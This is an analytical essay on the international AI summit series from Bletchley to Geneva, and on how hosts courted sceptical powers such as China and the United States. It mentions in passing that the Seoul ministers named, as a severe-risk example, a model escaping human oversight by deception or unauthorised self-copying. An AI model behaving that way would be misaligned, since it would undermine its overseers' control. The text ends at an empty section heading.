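# Keeping international AI safety summits going when major powers are sceptical

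## The AI summits and the states that doubt them

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments discuss with AI companies and researchers how artificial intelligence may affect their societies and what could go wrong with it. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India have held one each since. Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The series has no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. It continues only as long as some government offers to hold the next meeting and enough others attend.

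The difficult part has been getting major powers to attend the summits and sign the texts. The United States, China and Britain have each at some point declined to sign a text, objected to the format or put their effort into forums of their own.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman. No summit took place by then. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caused alarm, Rishi Sunak's government took up the plan but narrowed the subject to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that such systems had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic,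 harm", as quoted in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that Britain could force little on anyone. It lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A host in that position can do little more than invite and persuade, and Korea and Switzerland are no better placed.

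Each later host has also shifted the series towards its own interests. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes the focus as existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social effects in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. Hosts dropped the word "safety" from the title after the first meeting.

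| Date | Place and host | Official title or theme | Endorsers of the main text | Next host named at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Yes: South Korea, then France |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea, with Britain as co-chair | AI Seoul Summit; safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Yes: France |
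| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France, with India as co-organiser | AI Action Summit | 58 countries | Yes: India, in a speech by its prime minister |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit; "Welfare for all, happiness of all" | 88 countries and international organisations at adoption | Yes: Switzerland, then the United Arab Emirates |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva, Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | – | Yes: the United Arab Emirates |
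| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – | – |

### How a host prepares a summit

The host decides who comes and what they talk about. For Bletchley, Britain published five objectives on 4 September 2023, two months ahead, and a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI a week before the summit. About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). India's event was closer to a trade fair that included a summit, with more than 35,000 registrations and some 500 sessions, according to Middle East AI News in *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). Switzerland plans to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI, whereas earlier hosts sought presidents and prime ministers, Swissinfo reported in *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*. This also makes it easier for a government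 to take part if it would rather not send its leader.

A summit's main product is a declaration, a non-binding political text that states endorse at the end. Sherpas, the officials who negotiate for a head of state or government, prepare the text in advance. Countries agreed to the Bletchley declaration on the summit's opening day, so their officials must have settled the wording before the ministers met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to member states' delegates, shows part of the same process for New Delhi. Its preamble speaks for participants from "(number) countries", with the figure still to be filled in. The final text, which NewsX printed in *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, gives no number in that line. India may have wanted to let more countries join later, since more endorsements came in afterwards.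 CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* put the total above 90.

A host can also write a document that nobody else has to sign. Britain used its chair's summary to record ideas that would not have got through a negotiation among 28 governments, such as that developers might have to prove certain models safe before deploying them, or that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Participants agreed to discuss these ideas again at later summits but did not commit to any of them.

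Each summit also needs a country to volunteer to host the next one. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Britain already had two successors lined up. Korea would co-host a small virtual meeting within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley, though it actually opened after fifteen months. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduced by the Australian government, named France as the next host. The plan was less clear at Paris. Narendra Modi announced there that India would host the next summit, as the Indian Prime Minister's Office reported in *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*. But the signed statement, in the version Digital Watch published as *AI Action Summit*, omits India's summit and lists the coming milestones as a meeting in Kigali, a conference in China and two UN-linked events.

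Switzerland will have taken 28 months to go from first expressing interest in hosting an AI summit to opening one. Albert Rösti, a member of the Federal Council, the country's seven-person government, expressed that interest at the Paris summit in February 2025, the Council noted when it set out its reasons for hosting. It hoped to help shape the debate on AI governance and promote the country as a research hub. By January 2026 it had secured the money and completed its preparations in close contact with India, but it left the final decision to the Delhi summit, according to *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin made the formal announcement in New Delhi in February and named the Emirates as host for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). In April the non-profit group ICT4Peace ran a workshop for the government on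 possible outcomes, with 40 people from public administration, business, universities and civil society (ICT4Peace, 2026). *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that in August the Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate, put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, and promised that sponsors would have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

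Hosts have partly made up for the lack of a secretariat by sharing the work with the previous or next host. Britain co-chaired Seoul after hosting Bletchley. India co-organised Paris before hosting New Delhi, and the Emirates will co-chair Geneva. Some older forums formalise this with a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts coordinate the series. The AI summits have done something similar informally, with two hosts instead of three.

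### Other places to go

A government that dislikes the summits has plenty of alternatives, and hosts have to reckon with them:

- The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI issue principles and gather evidence for policymakers.
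- The Council of Europe took on the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- The Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and Korea launched in February 2023, covers the armed forces' use of AI.
- A network of AI safety institutes, state bodies that test models, grew out of a statement of intent that leaders adopted in Seoul.
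- AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunication agency since 2017, displays practical uses of AI; Geneva will hold its summit back to back with it, as NDTV reported in *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in July 2026, with participants from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).
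- The World AI Conference in Shanghai is where Xi Jinping presented China in July 2026 as a key force in global AI cooperation, as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).
- Pax Silica brings the United States together with partner countries to protect sensitive technologies and supply chains.

### Three kinds of doubt

A sceptical state is one that doubts a forum's subject, its format or its other members. It may attend all the same.

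Governments that are sceptical of AI safety usually think it slows innovation. Britain, which founded the summit series, is a good example. Ritchie and colleagues describe how, in July 2022, its ministers wanted regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" and to prefer guidance to new burdens on developers. Sixteen months later Britain hosted the world's first summit on catastrophic risk from AI. This kind of doubt can evidently fade quickly, and presumably it can return just as quickly.

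Other governments tolerate the subject but object to global governance itself, which they see as a threat to their sovereignty. President Trump, for example, opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

The remaining worry is that rivals will gain from the forum, by learning something or by acquiring respectability. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. On the second, ten countries and the EU met AI companies to agree a plan for testing models, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the governments involved. The list alone cannot prove why China was absent. But the same ten countries and the EU were the only parties to the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later,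 so the grouping looks more like one based on trust than an accident of scheduling.

Each of these doubts needs a different remedy. A host can win over a government that doubts the summit's subject by adding growth and development to the agenda. A government that fears for its sovereignty may accept a text that is plainly voluntary. Both remedies risk dilution, the weakening or widening of an agenda or text until reluctant states will accept it. Neither helps much with a state that distrusts the other participants, and the host's best tool there is probably a second, smaller meeting. Governments often hold more than one of these doubts at once.

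### Attending, signing, complying

States can take part at several levels: sending officials, sending a minister or leader, signing the text, and, at the highest level, funding the work or hosting a summit. Each state can raise or lower its involvement independently, and the large powers have done so. China signed at Bletchley, appears on neither of the Seoul lists, and signed again in Paris. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul but refused in Paris, as did Britain. ThePrint reported that the United States and China both endorsed the later New Delhi text.

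Far more countries attend the summits than sign their declarations. The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* puts attendance at Paris at more than 90 countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 signatories, so more than a third of the countries attending did not sign. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 endorsements, but that figure includes organisations such as the EU and a UN agricultural fund, so fewer than 88 states signed.

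Signatures at different summits also do not measure the same thing. Endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, to 88, but the New Delhi text was much easier to sign. It set out voluntary principles under seven headings, one of which was "secure & trusted AI", whereas the Bletchley text warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

Compliance has to be measured separately, by whether a government does what it said it would, because the declarations are not binding. Countries at Bletchley undertook, "depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led testing and safety research, but the list of signatories doesn't show whether they did. A government that refuses to sign can still do safety work. Britain had launched the world's first AI safety institute over a year before it declined to sign in Paris.

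### When a series is alive

A summit series is *persisting* when hosts keep calling meetings at roughly the expected interval, the states that matter to the subject keep coming, and participants still do some work on the problem they met to address. It has *stalled* when the next meeting is overdue or has no host, or when delegations meet but cannot agree on any next step, though participants still expect to resume. It has *lapsed* when nobody calls another meeting, whether or not anyone decided to end it. Most governments would rather let a forum drift than announce its closure, so a stall can be hard to tell from a lapse. As a rule of thumb, if twice the usual interval has passed and no government has offered to host, it is safer to assume the series has lapsed.

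*Surviving in name only* is harder to spot, because from outside it looks like success. Leaders arrive, adopt a text and welcome the next host, but no one works any more on the original problem, which for the AI summits was the risk from frontier systems. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, had this danger in mind when he wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that some international summits end with a group photo and few change the course of events. He and members of every other group in the lower house want the Geneva summit to put extreme risks at the centre and aim for results that others can verify.

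The series looks fairly healthy from its schedule alone, with a date, a venue and a budget for 2027 and a host for 2028. But the gaps between summits have grown each time, from between six and seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to nearly nine, then twelve, and then sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. Some slowing is to be expected as an emergency meeting becomes routine, but it is still odd for a forum on AI, which in Andrey's account grows more powerful by the week and the month.

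### The arguments for staying

Hosts and their allies press three main arguments on a reluctant government.

The argument for continuity is that governments should keep a forum going even when it produces little, because it is hard to rebuild once it stops. Officials lose their contacts, and a new host has to start over, beginning with the guest list. Participants at Bletchley reasoned this way from the outset, saying that no single summit could settle the challenges of frontier AI and that their talks would prepare for the next ones.

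According to the isolation argument, a state that stays away loses its influence over the rules that others write. The 2018 Lords committee made a version of this argument to its own government, warning that Britain could either define a role for itself in AI or "be relegated to the role of a passive observer".

The reputational argument is that a state loses standing or trust by staying away or refusing to sign. Summits can also offer prestige to states that take part. Middle East AI News, for example, presented the Emirates' two turns in a leading role as reflecting "growing international trust" in the country's approach to AI.

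## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 and 2024: bringing China in

China was the first reluctant government that a host tried to bring into the series, and Britain spent much of 2023 arguing with its own politicians and allies about whether to try. Sunak's government initially described the Bletchley summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", but had dropped that description by September. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times, "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China", though he added that Britain was still working out what part China would play.

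The invitation was awkward because a row had just broken out over an alleged spy in Parliament, who denied the accusation. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to officially label China a threat. Downing Street replied that Britain "must be in the room" with China, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*.

### The case for the invitation

Ministers defended inviting China mainly on safety grounds. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said when confirming the invitation that Britain could not protect its public "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", HuffPost UK reported. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that it would be dangerous for China to have one way of ensuring safety and everyone else another. A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) acknowledged in *Prime Minister's speech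 on AI* that some people would have left China out, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" unless Britain at least tried to involve every leading power.

This argument depended partly on China's expected progress in AI. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology interviewed in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), thought that Baidu's chatbot still lagged behind ChatGPT, sometimes even in Chinese. But he also expected heavy investment to narrow the gap, and the organisers of a forum on future systems could hardly wait until it had closed to include China.

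Britain also had more pragmatic motives. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team believed any agreement would mean far less without China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that several G7 leaders seemed likely to stay away, so a Chinese delegation would help Britain present itself as a leader in AI governance.

Ministers aimed nearly all of this at a British and allied audience, to justify inviting China. They made little public effort to persuade Beijing to attend.

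### The objections

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected that China was not part of the "free world". Other MPs worried about espionage and asked whether a rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology.

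Some allies were unhappy too. Britain and Japan disagreed over the invitation, according to a Nikkei report relayed by the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Air Street Press, an investor's publication, mentioned reports of objections from the EU and the United States. It also made the fullest argument about legitimacy, saying that democracies had not yet agreed among themselves on many of the issues and had little to gain from admitting a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions.

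Including an adversary also risks diluting the communiqué. A draft that Bloomberg saw two weeks before the summit already contained the phrase "catastrophic harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology (Fortune, 2023), and the text that China endorsed kept all of this. The central warning was therefore not weakened after that draft, but British officials may have softened the wording earlier, because Britain had invited China before circulating the draft.

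### What China joined at Bletchley

Beijing accepted the invitation but left its attendance in doubt. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The next day Xi Jinping presented his own Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed technological barriers and unilateral coercion. Chatham House thought China was leaving itself room to pull out at the last minute. Even in the final week Sunak could not promise with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*.

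Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage at Bletchley's opening session with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. He called for international cooperation on AI safety, and his delegation urged more representation for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). He also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop the technology. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that the last remark alluded to US chip controls. China still signed the summit's declaration that day.

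It is unclear whether China joined the senior meeting that Sunak chaired on the second day. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph, but Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that his ministry said he had attended. Both accounts could be true, since Wu could have attended without joining the meeting's agreement on testing models, which China did not back. The ministry declined to say why China did not back the agreement, and Britain would not comment on who had attended. Dowden had said beforehand that for some sessions of like-minded countries "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also suggested another explanation, that Wu was junior to the other participants.

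The arrangement worked well enough for Britain. China got a speaking role and was among the signatories, and Britain could reassure its critics that a smaller group had handled the testing agreement. If Wu really was in the room, the separation was looser than it looked, which matters if the worry is espionage. But the published testing plan contains general principles rather than technical secrets, so it is hard to see what he could have learned from it.

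In a smaller gesture, the UK government also listed Xi's initiative in its chair's summary, alongside Korean, African and UN projects, as a place for further discussion. This gave Beijing some recognition for a rival scheme without requiring Britain to concede anything.

### What the Bletchley Declaration asked of states

The governments that endorsed the declaration accepted that serious risks could come from deliberate misuse or from losing control of systems whose aims do not match human intent. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), their agenda was to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own risk-based policies, including tests and public expertise, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international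 network of research on frontier AI safety.

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration set no standard for any of this and gave nobody the job of checking, so it would be very difficult to catch China, or anyone else, breaking it. Truss's objection therefore remains largely untested.

The Bletchley Declaration set no firm deadline for another summit, but its signatories hoped for "meeting again in 2024". They also listed "future international AI Safety Summits" among the ways they would cooperate. By signing, China endorsed the idea of a series of summits but did not commit to attending them.

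Naming Korea and France as the next hosts on the first day made the plan for further summits much firmer, because a government that has publicly agreed to host a summit can't cancel it without embarrassment. The UK government reported that a spokesperson for the French presidency spoke of a "work cycle" and a "long-term collective effort", terms that suggest more than a single conference. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called Bletchley the first of a series. Later summits could return to the bolder ideas in the British chair's summary, so governments that disliked those ideas had a reason to attend.

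### A report to work on between summits

What is now the International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley. Sunak had proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN body that assesses climate research), to publish a report on the state of AI science. All the countries present welcomed the plan and, according to Sunak, promised to nominate experts.

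The result was a report, a more modest step than creating a new UN-style body. Britain's science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead the writing, and an advisory panel drew its members from the participating countries. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit.

The report made it easy for sceptical states to stay involved. A country could nominate a scientist without accepting any policy, and the work continued between summits. It also suited governments that disagreed about how likely the dangers were, because they could support further research without changing their positions.

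### Seoul: present but not signing

At Seoul in May 2024, the group behind the Bletchley testing plan issued the leaders' declaration. The UK government lists the group's members as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. A day later, ministers from 27 countries, together with the EU, adopted a broader statement.

The ministers' list adds Mexico and New Zealand to the Bletchley signatories and omits China, Brazil and Ireland. Nobody interpreted Ireland's absence as a break with the West. A country's signature may be missing because it objected, or because nobody with the authority to sign was there.

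The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* notes that Chinese officials, academics, companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul summit in person and that China took part in that day's safety discussions. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) report that China was involved but did not sign. None of the three sources gives a reason.

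The content offers a plausible one. Ministers at Seoul went well beyond Bletchley, as the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) makes clear:

- They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission.
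- They recognised a growing role for governments in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries.
- They planned to share testing data "as appropriate" and to write common testing guidelines through their safety institutes.

China had already stayed out of a testing agreement at Bletchley, and the same subject may have deterred it again. Beijing may also have disliked endorsing a follow-up to a leaders' declaration that it had no part in. But India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had no part in that declaration either and still signed the follow-up, so this cannot be the full explanation.

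Broadening the agenda does not seem to have helped. Korea and Britain added innovation and inclusivity to the Seoul agenda alongside safety, and ministers promised to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI, which is close to what the Chinese delegation had asked for at Bletchley. Yet China did not sign the Seoul text, though it had signed the narrower and more alarming one at Bletchley. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that Beijing cared more about what a text obliged governments to do than about how gloomy it was.

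The hosts did not treat China's missing signature as a withdrawal from the summits. Britain said publicly that it looked forward to "continued engagement" with China, and China signed the declaration in Paris nine months later. The informality of the series helped, since China could skip one text and sign the next without explaining itself.

### Homework due in Paris

Sixteen AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, if they had not already done so, explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said the companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model.

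The companies had to publish these frameworks before the next summit. Governments set themselves the same deadline for proposals on severe-risk thresholds and expected the final version of Bengio's report by then. These plans gave France an agenda before it had written its own, and any government that went to Paris could expect to see what the companies had produced.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) uses the company commitments as its example of how regular meetings keep participants accountable. It is probably right about the mechanism, because a company will find it harder to forget a promise to publish something before a named event, with ministers and rivals watching, than a promise with no date. But the memo predates the Paris summit and drew on input from people who had organised the earlier ones, so it cannot show that the deadline worked.

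The deadline also put more pressure on some participants than on others. Companies would be embarrassed if they arrived with nothing, and so would the governments that had signed the ministerial statement. China had promised nothing in Seoul. Zhipu's commitment gave Beijing an indirect interest at most, and there is no sign that it influenced China's decision to return. Because the deadline was tied to a summit, it also depended on the next host being willing to ask for the results.

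### An easier case than it looked

Bletchley was a success for the host. Sunak pointed out that some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him he would never reach an agreement with it, and that both groups were wrong. His government had taken political risks at home to achieve this.

But China was hesitant rather than opposed. In September 2023, the state-run China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) complained that China might be left out. Attending gave China a platform and let it present itself as a responsible power. Drexel suggested it might also buy time for China's own AI development. He doubted that the summit had brought the United States and China closer, given how recently Washington had tightened the chip controls. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful,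 noting that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining on bad terms.

Trager's comparison supports holding the meetings, but the Soviet Union accepted binding obligations under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty and China accepted none at Bletchley. Other governments wanted China to agree to something more specific on testing, but Britain and Korea could not persuade it and reached that agreement without China.

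The United States also strongly supported the summits in both years. Vice President Kamala Harris came to Bletchley, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety to coincide with it. So neither host faced a major power that thought the summits themselves were a mistake, and the methods that worked on China in 2023 might do very little to persuade such a government.

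## Paris, February 2025: the United States and Britain refuse to sign

The Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, was the deadline for everything that companies and governments had promised in Seoul. France, the host, had little interest in making that work the summit's focus. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that France had moved frontier risks down the agenda to promote its own vision of AI governance. It also said that France had signed declarations about grave dangers while playing those dangers down, and had almost sunk the EU's AI Act by trying to weaken new restrictions on powerful systems.

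### From "safety" to "action"

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. "Action" mostly meant getting people to adopt AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, was now part of the trust theme.

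The event was also far larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and India co-chaired it. In a working group on governance, 29 states, along with companies and civil society groups, spent seven months looking for points of consensus, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by the group's Indian and French chairs, Singh and Verdier.

The organisers thought a broader summit would appeal to more people. They reported in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that respondents around the world wanted a say in AI's design and governance rather than to be passive consumers of it. They also promised a shift "from science fiction to reality". Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, said before the summit that France had not changed the global conversation by itself, and that people were already talking about AI's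 tangible effects, which she was happy about.

The new agenda was a reasonable bet. Most governments have no frontier AI company to supervise and can add little to a discussion about testing frontier models, but they all have workers and power grids that AI may affect. It also seemed to suit the Trump administration, then three weeks old, better than a summit on catastrophic risk. Caroli notes that the administration agreed with Macron's move towards opportunity, investment and lighter regulation.

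France wanted investment as well as signatures. AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the organisers hoped to make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by American and Chinese competition. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced a €200 billion plan for Europe, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. Caroli thinks the size of the event helped to attract money but made consensus much harder.

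### What the signatories agreed to

The full title of the declaration is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the adopted text, in which the signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
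- innovation without market concentration;
- a positive effect on jobs and growth;
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
- better coordination of international governance.

The summit produced few practical measures. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and supported a network of observatories on employment. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

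The official documents still use the word "safety", so Caroli's remark that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from them is slightly too strong. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made. But the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", broadly the reliability of what people read and see. They did not mention the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, or Bengio's report, which had come out less than two weeks earlier.

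Sources differ on the number of signatories. The Canadian list has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Late endorsements may explain some of the difference.

By any of these counts, support had widened greatly since Bletchley, and China was back among the signatories. But six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Canadian list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended the summit, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that several countries from the Bletchley process besides the United States and Britain refused to sign, but he does not name them or give their reasons.

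### Washington's unofficial objections

The United States gave no official reason for its refusal, Agence Europe noted. Its objections to the text are known only from unofficial accounts, which overlap but don't quite match. Politico reported that the Americans disliked the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI, according to heise online's *AI summit in Paris*. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that they had demanded a statement without any reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Caroli adds that they objected to the references to diversity and to what they saw as too much multilateralism.

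If the Times was right, the Americans got one of their three demands. The final text does not mention existential risk, but the environment and the UN both feature prominently. France may have dropped existential risk to please Washington, although France was already inclined to do so.

There is little sign that the hosts made concessions in the last few days. The version of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025) that EU delegations received on 7 February is almost identical to the final text. The only substantial change is that the signatories no longer claimed to have worked towards a "mapping" of AI governance and instead took note of discussions in other forums. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the EU's member states had approved the statement by the evening of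 6 February. Any major concession to Washington after that would probably have meant consulting 27 governments again. Two of the disputed words were also in the title, where any change would have been obvious.

### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance came closest to a public explanation in his speech on the second day. He said he had come to talk about opportunity and was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reproduces his four policy aims: to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", to encourage growth because "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, to keep AI free from ideological bias, and to make sure that the technology creates jobs.

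Most of Vance's complaints were about European law. He criticised the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the EU's data protection rules, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Paris statement, by contrast, was non-binding and contained no rules for companies. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green point out in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that Vance even shared some of the statement's aims, such as AI that benefits workers. They suggest he might have seen ideological bias in words like "inclusive", and that the emphasis on sustainability might have clashed with his plans for more energy.

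Vance also warned governments against working with authoritarian regimes on technology, an obvious reference to China. Zhang Guoqing, China's vice-premier, was sitting yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reports that Vance had already walked out of Macron's gala dinner in protest at Chinese comments.

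France's new agenda suited Vance's wish to talk about opportunity, but did little to address his objection to foreign rules and nothing to address his distrust of China. France had also added the environment, inclusion and the UN to the agenda, which gave the Americans more to object to.

### Britain's refusal

Britain's decision was more surprising. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank Ifri had expected the American refusal because of the declaration's wording, but she thought the Bletchley Declaration had gone in roughly the same direction as the Paris text. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had stayed at home and sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle. On the Monday, after the American objections had become public, Kyle said that Britain was still negotiating and "engaging fully with the French", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

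A day later his government declined to sign. A spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security".

Britain's reasons were nearly the opposite of Washington's. The Americans reportedly wanted less global governance in the text, while Britain complained that the text was too vague about it. Both British criticisms were fair. On governance, the signatories called for "global reflection" and listed other forums without saying which should do what. They said nothing about national security. According to a footnote in the draft, the statement was limited to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. But governments at Bletchley had still named cyberattacks and biotechnology as dangers under the same limit.

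Many observers doubted that these were the real reasons. According to heise online, some reports claimed that London saw little point in a joint declaration without the United States and did not want to oppose Washington. Tasioulas and colleagues also thought that Britain was aligning itself with Washington, though they noted that it already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with in the statement.

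Starmer's spokesman said Britain was "not aware of the US reasons or position". The press had widely reported the American objections, so this was true at most in the sense that the US government had not formally explained its refusal.

Britain's other decisions in Paris make it harder to argue that it simply copied the Americans. It backed a separate statement on cybersecurity and joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France leads with the UN Environment Programme and the UN's International Telecommunication Union. By joining, Britain accepted a UN role and an environmental agenda, both of which Washington reportedly wanted to keep out of the main text. Kyle also said that week he would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies.

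Britain may still have wanted to avoid disagreeing publicly with Washington over such a closely watched document. Most likely, it found the text weak, lost little by rejecting it and preferred not to stand apart from its closest ally. Its stated concern for security was probably sincere as well, since it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days.

### How the hosts handled it

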